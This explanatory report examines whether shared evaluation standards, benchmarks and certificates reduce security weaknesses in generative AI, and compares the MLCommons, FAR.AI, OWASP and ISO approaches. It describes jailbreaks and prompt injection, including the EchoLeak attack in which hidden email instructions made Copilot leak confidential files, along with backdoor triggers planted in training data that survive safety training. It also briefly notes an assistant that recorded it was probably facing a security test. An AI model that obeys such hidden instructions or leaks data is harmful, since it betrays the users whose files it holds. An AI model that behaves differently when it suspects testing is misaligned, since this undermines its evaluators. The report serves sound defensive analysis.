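# Whether shared evaluation standards reduce security vulnerabilities in generative AI

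## What a security vulnerability is in generative AI, and what a shared standard could change

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code and other content in answer to a request. Companies now build them into email, search, customer service and programming tools. There the systems read private documents and sometimes act on a user's behalf, which makes them worth attacking. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have responded with shared evaluation standards, which are published tests, testing methods or lists of requirements that several organisations apply in the same way. Supporters hope these standards will reduce exploitable weaknesses, while critics expect them to raise test scores and add paperwork without reducing those weaknesses.

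Specialists in the field want such standards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank possible projects by cost-effectiveness. Specifications for rigorous attack testing ranked second and technical security standards seventh. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for a firm that sells such testing.

### Where attacks enter a system

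In this report, a generative AI system is a model together with its safeguards, tools, data and surrounding application. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make the system break its owner's security rules, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

An employee might ask an office email assistant to summarise the week's messages about a project. The application adds the company's standing instructions, fetches the relevant emails and files, and sends everything to the model as one long text. The model writes a summary, and it may also call a tool, such as the calendar or the function that sends mail. Filters check the model's input and output for forbidden content.

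The employee may be the attacker and use a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, such as assistance with a cyberattack. Some jailbreaks work once, on one request, but a universal jailbreak can be reused and works on most harmful requests in a field. The research organisation FAR.AI sets the threshold at more than 75% of such requests.

In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system obeys them. The attacker doesn't need a login, because an outsider can email an employee who uses the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, calls this "indirect" because it also applies the term "prompt injection" to instructions that a user types in directly. The indirect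 kind often harms the user, who may only have asked for a summary.

The attacker often aims to cause a data leak. The assistant can read the employee's mailbox, so an attacker who controls the assistant can try to extract the contents. Models can also leak data by reproducing personal details they memorised in training.

Poisoned training data enters before the company buys the assistant. Developers collect text from a huge number of websites, and an attacker who controls some of those sites can plant material that teaches the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such hidden triggers survived later training, including safety training.

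The software around the model can also have ordinary flaws, such as a badly configured permission or an unsafe way of displaying a web link. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis for an AI security response team at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated at a workshop that secure development practices would have removed about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). This is one practitioner's impression, but it suggests that much of the problem is familiar. Each kind of flaw can also make the other easier to exploit. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) gives the example of a conventional code flaw that lets an attacker tamper with a model's inputs, which makes a prompt injection possible.

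*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's email and documents. A stranger could send an employee one email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with the confidential files it needed, and place secrets in its answer in a form that the application would automatically send to the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything. The attack required both a model that followed a stranger's instructions and gaps in how the application handled links and images.

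### How a model weakness differs from a software bug

In ordinary software, programmers can usually find the line of code that causes a vulnerability. In SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites, a visitor types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by passing the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database won't run the text as a command, whatever it says.

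Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate, nothing inside the model marks that line as data rather than an instruction. Developers can train the model to be wary or label the CV as outside material, and both make the attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks a complete fix may never come, and advises designers to limit what the system can do if an attack succeeds.

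The difference between vulnerabilities in generative AI and those in conventional software is one of degree. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) observes that common software vulnerabilities come from isolated mistakes and often need only small code changes, whereas many well-known model weaknesses have no known fix and engineers struggle to explain individual failures. The paper adds that conventional computing also has unfixable problems, such as the Spectre class of flaws in modern processors. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that many reported prompt injections look like ordinary injection flaws in which the dangerous input arrives through a model. Developers can repair those in the usual way.

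A model weakness also appears only some of the time. Most systems choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one try and work on the next. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) ran each attack prompt ten times and scored the answers for harmfulness. Most prompts got the same score every time, but for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top. A tester who tried one of those prompts only once could easily have concluded that the model resisted it.

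A weakness may also come back, because developers often retrain and adjust their models, and each change can disturb behaviour that nobody meant to touch. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran matched attacks on three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude. Resistance improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but the next minor release lost most of the gain. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found similar reversals in the security of the code that successive models write. The cause is unclear, though the paper cites earlier work in which further training on harmless data weakened safety training unevenly. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested.

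### Attack success rate

Model weaknesses are probabilistic, so testers report them as rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under stated test conditions. These two measures can differ widely. Suppose testers try each of 100 harmful requests 50 times, and each request gets through exactly once. The success rate is then 2% if they count attempts (100 of 5,000) and 100% if they count goals.

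Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how the chance of a successful attack grows with the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and 392 tries, a number they take from a published jailbreak study, the chance is about 98%, even though the defence is the same. Two success rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of tries, used comparable goals and judged success with equal accuracy.

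A success rate of zero needs to be interpreted with the same care. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a developer's public invitation to trick an AI assistant into revealing a secret file by emailing it. More than 6,000 emails arrived, and the secret never leaked. The result is encouraging for this assistant, which ran on a model specially trained against prompt injection and was instructed not to reply to emails. But even if all 6,000 attempts had been independent, the result would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 2,000. The attempts were not independent, because the assistant noted in its memory that it was probably facing a security exercise.

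### Three instruments, and two things they can demand

Shared standards come in three main forms. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, run the same way on every system. This makes the test easy to repeat and the results easy to compare. The attacks in a benchmark are usually static, meaning that nobody adapts them to the system being tested.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers and search for failures. A red-teaming standard fixes the method (what access testers get, how long they have, and how they report) but lets them choose the attacks. Testers can therefore use adaptive attacks, which they revise based on how the target responds. Two teams following the same method may still find different failures.

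Certification is a formal statement, usually by an outside body, that a product or organisation meets a standard. It adds no test of its own, so its value to a buyer depends on the standard and on how thoroughly the certifier checked.

Standards in any of these forms can also differ in what they demand. A process standard prescribes what an organisation must do. One example is the set of baseline requirements for AI security from the European standards body ETSI, with which David C aligns advice under headings such as staff awareness, secure design and monitoring. An outcome standard prescribes how the system must perform under attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines one, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, under which no known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

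Each type of standard leaves a different gap. A company can train its staff, document its design and keep logs while its product remains easy to break. Testing against an outcome standard can reveal this weakness, but only for the attacks and harms the standard lists, and Timm and colleagues state that meeting theirs does not guarantee a secure model. They are more definite about failure, stating that a model that falls short lacks defences other developers have already described publicly and put into use.

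### How a standard could reduce vulnerabilities

A standard makes a system safer only if testers find a weakness, someone fixes it, the fix holds against new attacks, and attackers do not simply move to another weakness or another product. Shortfalls at each of these steps compound. If testers found 80% of the weaknesses in a system, developers fixed 80% of those and 80% of the fixes held, only about half of the original weaknesses would stay fixed, and that figure does not account for attackers who move elsewhere. Each of the main disputes about standards concerns one of these four steps.

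The first step a shared standard could change is finding vulnerabilities. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can discover, and that new attacks can make a result outdated. The debate over whether standard tests resemble real attacks is about this step.

A vulnerability can be fixed only if the finding reaches someone who can act on it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. More than one party may also need to know. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre) points out that one jailbreak can work on models from several companies, and that a poisoned dataset may concern the data's supplier and the makers of products built on the model, as well as the model's developer. Even when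 everyone is willing to act, developers can improve the score that revealed a weakness instead of repairing the weakness, which is what critics of fixed standards fear. Disputes over certificates are largely about whether an outside body has made sure that vulnerabilities were found and fixed.

Even in ordinary software, a fix that stops one attack may not stop the next. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI models repair vulnerable programs, then kept attacking them. After the defender had stopped the first exploit, another one succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. The exact percentage is unreliable because of how the intervals overlap, but stopping the first exploit was plainly not enough. Prompt injection should be even harder to fix permanently, since an attacker can reword a blocked instruction in endless ways.

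Attackers can also switch to a less protected field or product. When Timm and colleagues tested xAI's Grok 4.5 in July 2026, they found none of the ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that expert testers had found in the previous version. In the other four fields, the new version had about as many as before, or more. They found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker can therefore "shop around", as they put it, which limits what a standard can achieve when only the more careful companies adopt it. Being able to switch products matters less for prompt injection against a particular firm, because the attacker has to break whatever assistant that firm uses, though Sinha and colleagues would add that the attacker can still choose a weak point outside the model.

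### Scores, vulnerabilities and incidents

People who say a standard "works" may mean that scores have improved, that systems have fewer vulnerabilities, or that there are fewer incidents (cases where someone exploits a vulnerability). Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Scores can improve because the test has changed. The industry consortium MLCommons measures how far jailbreaks raise a model's rate of unsafe answers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the rate rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, a gap of about 7.6 percentage points. The earlier version reported a gap of 19.8 points for text systems. The 2026 paper cautions against reading the drop as direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, prompts, attacks and method of judging answers all differ between the two versions.

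A vulnerability can also exist without an incident. Researchers at Aim Security reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the public learned of it in June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of the flaw, lists exploitation as "none", so the fix removed a serious vulnerability without changing the number of known incidents.

The number of incidents depends on attackers' interest as much as on defenders' work, and that interest is growing. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as the usual bait for human readers. If more criminals try such attacks, incidents could rise even while the average system becomes harder to break. A low count can also make systems look safer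 than they are. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but according to David C, the attacks peaked only around 2010, once a great many websites used databases and few had dealt with the risk.

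## How existing benchmarks, red-teaming standards and certificates work

Shared standards involve anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of attacks on a model. Two benchmarks, from MLCommons and FAR.AI, show how testers turn a model's answers into a security score and how much that score depends on choices buyers never see.

### MLCommons' Jailbreak Benchmark

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark, a draft that the MLCommons consortium released in October 2025. The benchmark builds on AILuminate, the consortium's existing test of whether chatbots give hazardous answers.

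The test starts with 1,200 undisguised requests covering twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, privacy violations and self-harm. Some are written as if by a naive user and others as if by someone with technical knowledge. The testers send each request to the system, and a second language model, the evaluator, labels the response "violating" or "non-violating". The share of non-violating responses is the system's baseline safety score.

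A program then rewrites each request using every attack tactic on a list. Some tactics place the request in a fictional scenario or add a false claim of authority, and others disguise the text by encoding or translating it. The testers send the rewritten requests, and the same evaluator labels the responses. The attacks are static and each fits in a single message. Version 0.5 leaves out attacks that use a search algorithm to find the most effective wording.

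The main measure is the Resilience Gap, the baseline safety score minus the score under attack. Across 39 text systems, the average score fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of about 19.8 percentage points. A smaller trial tested five systems that accept images, using requests that paired a picture with a short question, such as a photo of bleach with "Should I drink this?" The gap in that trial was about 25.3 points.

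A system can have a small gap and still be insecure. Of the twelve hazards in the text test, sexual content had the smallest gap, at 6.4 points, but it also had the lowest safety score both before and during the attacks. The systems already gave so many violating answers before the attacks that the score had less room to drop. Readers therefore need both scores to interpret the gap.

MLCommons also grades each system by comparing its rate of violating responses with a reference system's. A system is "Good" if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, and "Poor" if it is at least three times that rate. The thresholds on the results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, imply a reference rate of about 15%, so a system could give violating responses to almost 23% of prompts and still be "Good", which here means roughly typical of its competitors. Only the top grade,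 "Excellent", has a fixed limit (0.1%), and no system reached it. Under attack, 35 of the 39 systems dropped at least one grade, six dropped two, and none scored above "Good".

The choice of tactics also affects the average score. The two most effective tactics lowered scores sharply, while the least effective one barely changed them. Every tactic has equal weight, so adding weak ones would raise the average without making any system more secure. An attacker would still use the tactic that works best. Goel and colleagues accept this limit and state that their grades do not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

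Buyers could not have used version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark to choose a product. MLCommons tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and it published the results without naming the models, as its policy requires for benchmarks in development. The results also provide little information about commercial services, because their developers usually add further safeguards around the model.

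### How grading errors affect the gap

The evaluator makes many mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared five candidate evaluators on 921 examples and on versions of those examples rewritten with the attack tactics. The one they chose passed 17.1% of violating responses as safe and flagged 29.7% of non-violating responses as violating. Another candidate raised false alarms only 1.3% of the time but missed 84.8% of violating responses.

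A false-alarm rate of 29.7% could account for much of the result. Suppose that 19 of every 100 responses under attack were truly violating. The evaluator would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 81, for a total of 40 flags per 100 responses, the rate the benchmark reported. The same false-alarm rate cannot have applied at baseline, where the evaluator flagged only 20 of every 100 responses, because it would have produced about 30 flags even if every response were harmless.

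There are two likely explanations. The examples used to check the evaluator may have been unusually hard, in which case it made fewer mistakes on the real responses. Or it may raise more false alarms when a response follows an attack, in which case part of the Resilience Gap comes from the evaluator, not the systems. The published figures are not enough to tell which is right. Goel and colleagues say the evaluator's accuracy is too low for a finished benchmark, but they consider the signal stable enough for broad grades. MLCommons advises against relying on it for high-stakes decisions.

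The problem persisted into the next version. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) presented version 0.7 in February 2026 without any scores. They explain that an evaluator's overall accuracy can hide its failures on particular types of attack, so publishing comparisons between systems could mislead readers.

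Version 0.7 classifies attacks into four families: small changes to wording, encodings, open attempts to override the rules, and requests assembled from several parts. Each attack belongs in exactly one category, according to how it manipulates the model. This should let two laboratories test the same range of attacks and help them tell a real improvement from a change in the test. MLCommons can also add an attack quickly if it spreads among practitioners or attracts serious press coverage.

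The classification still covers only single messages typed by a user. It excludes longer conversations and indirect prompt injection, such as the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Version 1.0 followed later in 2026, with the changes in method described earlier.

The companies that may one day receive these grades can help write the test. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have taken part in the working group. These companies know how attacks and defences work in practice, but they also have a stake in what the test includes.

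### How FAR.AI builds and filters its attacks

FAR.AI tests commercial models and names them. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, counts universal jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request and can work as attacks on their own. The others strengthen an attack, disguise its content or follow the model's first answer with a prepared message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and another 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

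The attacks cover 360 harmful requests, which the team calls attacker goals, with 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are openly malicious, and the rest are for technical information that has little legitimate use. Two outside specialists reviewed each request in the second group. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industrial work.

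Three automated graders score each response. One judges whether it gives usable help, another whether it addresses the goal, and the third how many of the expected harmful details it contains. An attack succeeds on a goal only if the response passes all three. The graders do not check whether the information is correct, so a successful attack shows that the safeguards failed but not how much the response would help a real attacker.

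Running every combination on every goal would cost too much, so the team filters the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and field:

1. Each combination tries eight goals and advances if it succeeds on at least four.
2. The survivors try 24 new goals and must succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations try all 72 goals, and those that reach the 75% threshold count as universal jailbreaks.

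The first stage rarely discards a good attack by chance. If a combination works on 75% of goals and the results are independent, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight goals.

### What FAR.AI found

The four current models fell into two groups.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
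|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000, if one exists |

The raw counts understate how much the expert helped, because the expert's set was half the size of the random one. About 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several fields at once.

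Even so, the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five fields, the two methods' success rates rose and fell together closely (a rank correlation of 0.93). A cheap random test therefore seems able to show where a poorly defended model is weak, even though it underestimates how badly an expert could exploit the weakness. The correlation doesn't cover the two models on which neither method found a universal jailbreak.

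Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in biology, as described earlier, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in the newer version overall. Results for each field matter because a single total would have hidden this improvement, and a test of biology alone would have missed the weaknesses in other fields. The previous Claude and GPT models in the test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in any field.

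### What the cost figures mean

The $58 figure is an average, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on random search against Grok 4.5 by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives a figure of $24 for the cyber field alone.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves reliable. In simplified form:

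cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The full calculation also adjusts for near-duplicates. Ten versions of one trick amount to one weakness, and an attacker searching at random is less likely to find it than to find one of ten unrelated weaknesses.

Outside biology, this method gives estimates of $102 to $206 per field for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The amounts change with the assumptions, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in every variation the team tried. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

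The $14,000 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower limit on what an attacker should expect to spend to find a jailbreak. If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations would work. Timm and colleagues convert a limit of this kind into dollars. The figure applies only to an attacker who searches FAR.AI's combinations the way FAR.AI did, and another method might find a jailbreak for less.

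This version of the leaderboard excludes adaptive attacks, the most obvious alternative to static ones. Timm and colleagues explain that a new search against each model would take too many resources across so many combinations and goals. They add that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for the two models with the best results. The team also tested only chat responses, so the leaderboard does not show whether an assistant would obey instructions hidden in an email.

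### How often FAR.AI's graders are wrong

FAR.AI's graders tend to make the opposite mistake from MLCommons' evaluator. When the team compared the graders' verdicts with human judgements of 600 responses, the graders had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

These misses make the 75% threshold stricter in practice. If the graders missed successes evenly across all goals, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of them to score 75%. In biology, the graders missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even a perfect attack would score only about 67% on average and would not count. The ten biological jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3 show that the misses are not spread this evenly. Still, finding none in Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of security than it would be if the graders caught every success.

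The graders' rate of missing real jailbreaks is unknown for the strongest models, because the human-checked sample included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and none was a real jailbreak. Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two groups of models, given the hundreds of universal jailbreaks in one group and none in the other.

### The Minimal Standard and newer results

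To help developers meet the Minimal Standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers of defence, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning, so that one layer can stop what another misses. The launch post suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major model release, but its July figures predate newer models from Google and OpenAI. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes more recent results. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure was 1.4%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it collects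 attacks through public red-teaming competitions.

These percentages are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's results because Gray Swan measures how often one attempt succeeds, whereas FAR.AI counts attacks that can be reused across a field. If 20 attempts were independent, a 5.7% chance of success per attempt would become a 69% chance of at least one success, and 1.4% would become about 25%.

### Testing standards for applications

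The benchmarks above mainly test how a model answers harmful requests. Other standards cover the whole application, including its data and tools. These standards leave more of the work to the tester, and their value depends on what counts as a pass.

AI-STR-01, which the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) published in 2024, covers security testing for applications built on generative models. It pairs requirements with test methods and expected results, and an application passes a test if the tester observes the expected result. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its work on web security, produces the AI Security Verification Standard, a list of statements for a tester to verify, sorted into three levels of rigour. OWASP also issued a GenAI Red Teaming Manual in October 2026.

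The wording of a requirement determines what passing it shows. Suppose a standard requires an office email assistant to screen incoming messages for hidden instructions. A tester could pass the assistant after confirming that a filter exists and blocks a few samples. A stricter standard might require the tester to plant hidden instructions in 100 emails and pass the assistant only if it follows none of them. Passing the stricter test would show that the company's defence withstood a particular set of attacks, not just that it was installed.

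Even if all 100 attempts in the stricter test failed, the true success rate for emails of that kind could still be as high as about 3%, by the same reasoning as for FAR.AI's lower limit. An attacker who studied the filter and rewrote the message might do better. A claim that a product "meets" a testing standard therefore means little unless the buyer can see which requirements the tester applied, which attacks they tried and how many succeeded.

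### Baseline requirements and certificates

ETSI EN 304 223, the European baseline for AI security, contains 13 principles covering a system from design to retirement. Developers must test the security of their systems, but the baseline sets no maximum attack success rate. ETSI does not certify products itself, so a company's claim to meet the standard may rest on its own assessment or an outside body's.

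ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a company's management of AI. A certified company must have a working system for setting objectives, assessing risks, choosing controls, checking results and correcting failures. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, usually for three years with a surveillance audit each year. The auditors examine records and interview staff to see whether the company follows its own procedures. They do not have to attack the company's products, so certification is not a test of product security.

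A company can bring attack results into this process. Goel and colleagues suggest that it set a maximum acceptable Resilience Gap for each hazard before releasing a system. It would keep the test logs for its auditors and record what it did when a system exceeded the limit. These records would give auditors more concrete evidence than a written policy. Goel and colleagues also recommend testing again after the model changes or new kinds of attack appear.

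The company would still choose the limit. One company might accept a gap of 5 points and another a gap of 30, and both could document their reasons and follow their procedures. A customer could not tell from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate which company had the more secure product, but could learn that someone in the company is responsible for the risk and that an outsider has checked how the company handles it.

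AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using tools), is closer to a product test. According to Goel and colleagues, it requires ongoing technical testing, red teaming and incident response plans. Certification therefore involves attacking the product as well as reviewing the company's procedures. The assurance it offers depends on which attacks the testers try and how many successful attacks they tolerate.

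### The instruments compared

The pass marks below range from a measured resistance to attack to an auditor's judgement of a company's procedures.

| Instrument | Object tested | Pass mark | Who tests | How often it is renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5 | Open-weight models | None; five grades, mostly relative to a reference system | MLCommons | Through new versions; v0.7 and v1.0 followed in 2026 |
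| FAR.AI Minimal Standard | Commercial models with their safeguards | No known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks works reliably | FAR.AI | Leaderboard updates planned for each major model release |
| Gray Swan misuse benchmarks | Models and their safeguards | None; a lower success rate is better | Gray Swan | With new model releases |
| WDTA AI-STR-01 | Applications built on generative models | The expected result in each test | The developer or a hired tester | No certificate period; depends on the user |
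| OWASP AI Security Verification Standard | AI applications and their supporting systems | Every requirement at the chosen level verified | The developer or a hired tester | No certificate period; depends on the user |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security practices over a system's lifetime | The listed requirements met | The company or an outside assessor | ETSI issues no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | An auditor finds that the management system meets the standard | An independent certification body | Usually every three years, with yearly audits |
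| AIUC-1 | AI agents and the company's controls | Requirements on security, safety, reliability and other areas met | Outside auditors and technical testers | Ongoing testing required |

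## The case that shared standards make systems more secure

Supporters of shared standards argue that developers describe their own security in ways that make competing models hard to compare. According to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor, which can show improvement but doesn't show customers whether a competitor's model is harder to break. "To compare safeguards fairly, you need a shared yardstick," the post says. MLCommons wants its benchmarks to supply "a common language of evaluation" for developers, researchers, regulators and the public. Governments have also backed the idea. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the EU, writes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that "we need shared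 ways to understand these systems". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, also calls for common measurements.

Shared evaluation standards can make systems more secure only if someone acts differently once results are comparable, so the case for them depends on who would do so and why.

### What makes two results comparable

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla et al., 2024) offers a framework for describing any test of a generative AI system. It expresses every measurement as the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. Testers define each of these four parts precisely, turn the definitions into procedures, and then apply the procedures. The framework extends one that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier devised for concepts such as democracy,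 which researchers often measured without first agreeing on a definition.

For the office email assistant, a laboratory might measure the share (amount) of successful prompt injections (concept) among the assistant's responses (instances) to emails that a determined criminal would send (population). Two laboratories could both report "5%" and mean different things. One might count an attack as successful only if confidential data leaves the company, while the other counts any sign that the assistant followed the hidden instruction. They might also use different emails, with one laboratory taking them from a public collection and the other hiring an expert to write them.

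Test results depend heavily on which interactions the tester samples. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a tester who samples from red-teaming sessions will greatly overestimate how often a search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use. If security testers sample old or clumsy attacks, they will instead underestimate what a skilled attacker can do.

As its authors say, the framework doesn't explain how to carry out a measurement, what is worth measuring or what decisions should follow. It also concerns measurement in general, not security. It therefore supports the claim that testers can make their results comparable, but leaves open whether comparable results make systems harder to attack. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, add that separating definitions from procedures lets people without technical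 training join the debate about what a test should measure.

### Buyers who cannot see security

In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market when buyers can't tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to AI security if buyers value security but can't judge it before they buy, and sellers save money by neglecting it.

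Suppose buyers would pay $100 per user for a well-defended assistant and $60 for a poorly defended one. The first costs $85 to supply and the second $50, and half of the assistants on sale are well defended. Buyers who can't tell which is which will pay at most the average value, $80. Sellers of well-defended assistants would lose $5 per user at that price, so they leave the market or cut their defences. Only poorly defended assistants remain, and the price falls to $60. Nobody offers a well-defended assistant, even though some buyers would have paid $100 for one and it costs $85 to supply.

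A trustworthy test would let careful sellers charge the full $100, but it has to be quite accurate. The table shows the profit per user before any seller leaves the market, assuming that the test passes every well-defended product and that a product that fails sells for $60.

| Seller | No test | Perfect test | Test that passes 10% of poorly defended products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defended | −$5 | $15 | About $11 |
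| Poorly defended | $30 | $10 | About $14 on average |

With the imperfect test, the careful seller stays in business, but the careless one earns more, because one careless product in ten sells for nearly as much as a secure one. These figures are invented, and fines or lost reputation could reverse this result. Still, a mediocre test can keep secure products on the market, but it may take a much better one to get careless sellers to invest in security. Supporters tend to treat these two effects as one.

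A buyer's incentive to pay for security also depends on who an attack harms. A company that buys an assistant bears the loss when a prompt injection exposes its files, so it has reason to pay for protection. When a stranger uses a jailbreak to get help with a weapon, the victims are usually not the model's customers, who may even prefer a model that refuses less. Akerlof's argument is therefore strongest for prompt injection, which neither MLCommons' benchmark nor FAR.AI's leaderboard tests. Progress on testing for it may be slow. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, reports that members of the measurement network agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but had not settled on how.

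Some sellers invest in safeguards without a common measure. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady work, most of which must have come before its leaderboard existed. Reputation, fear of regulation or a developer's own convictions may be enough to motivate some companies. But RAND, an American research organisation, notes that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about whether self-regulation is adequate across the industry.

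If buyers respond to a shared measure, similarly capable products should begin to differ in sales or price after testers publish results that name each product, and sellers whose products did badly should spend more on defence.

### The weakest available model

FAR.AI's own argument does not depend on customers at all. Because attackers can shop around, everyone's security "greatly depends on the weakest collection of reachable, frontier models". If c₁ to cₙ are the costs of breaking each available model, the attacker's cost is the smallest of them:

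attacker's cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Strengthening the best-defended model leaves this minimum unchanged. On FAR.AI's July figures, bringing Grok 4.5 up to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro would have raised the minimum from $58 to $278, and raising it into the thousands would have required improving both models. A shared floor directs effort to the least-defended models, which determine the minimum.

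The argument holds only if attackers can access every model and the models are about equally useful. An easy jailbreak is of little use on a model that can't do what the attacker needs. Open-weight models are a more serious difficulty, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to refuse less. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A floor that covers only commercial services would therefore keep a given level of cyber capability from attackers for a matter of months. Defenders can use that time to repair their software, but the protection then ends unless the floor also covers open-weight developers, who have fewer ways to meet it.

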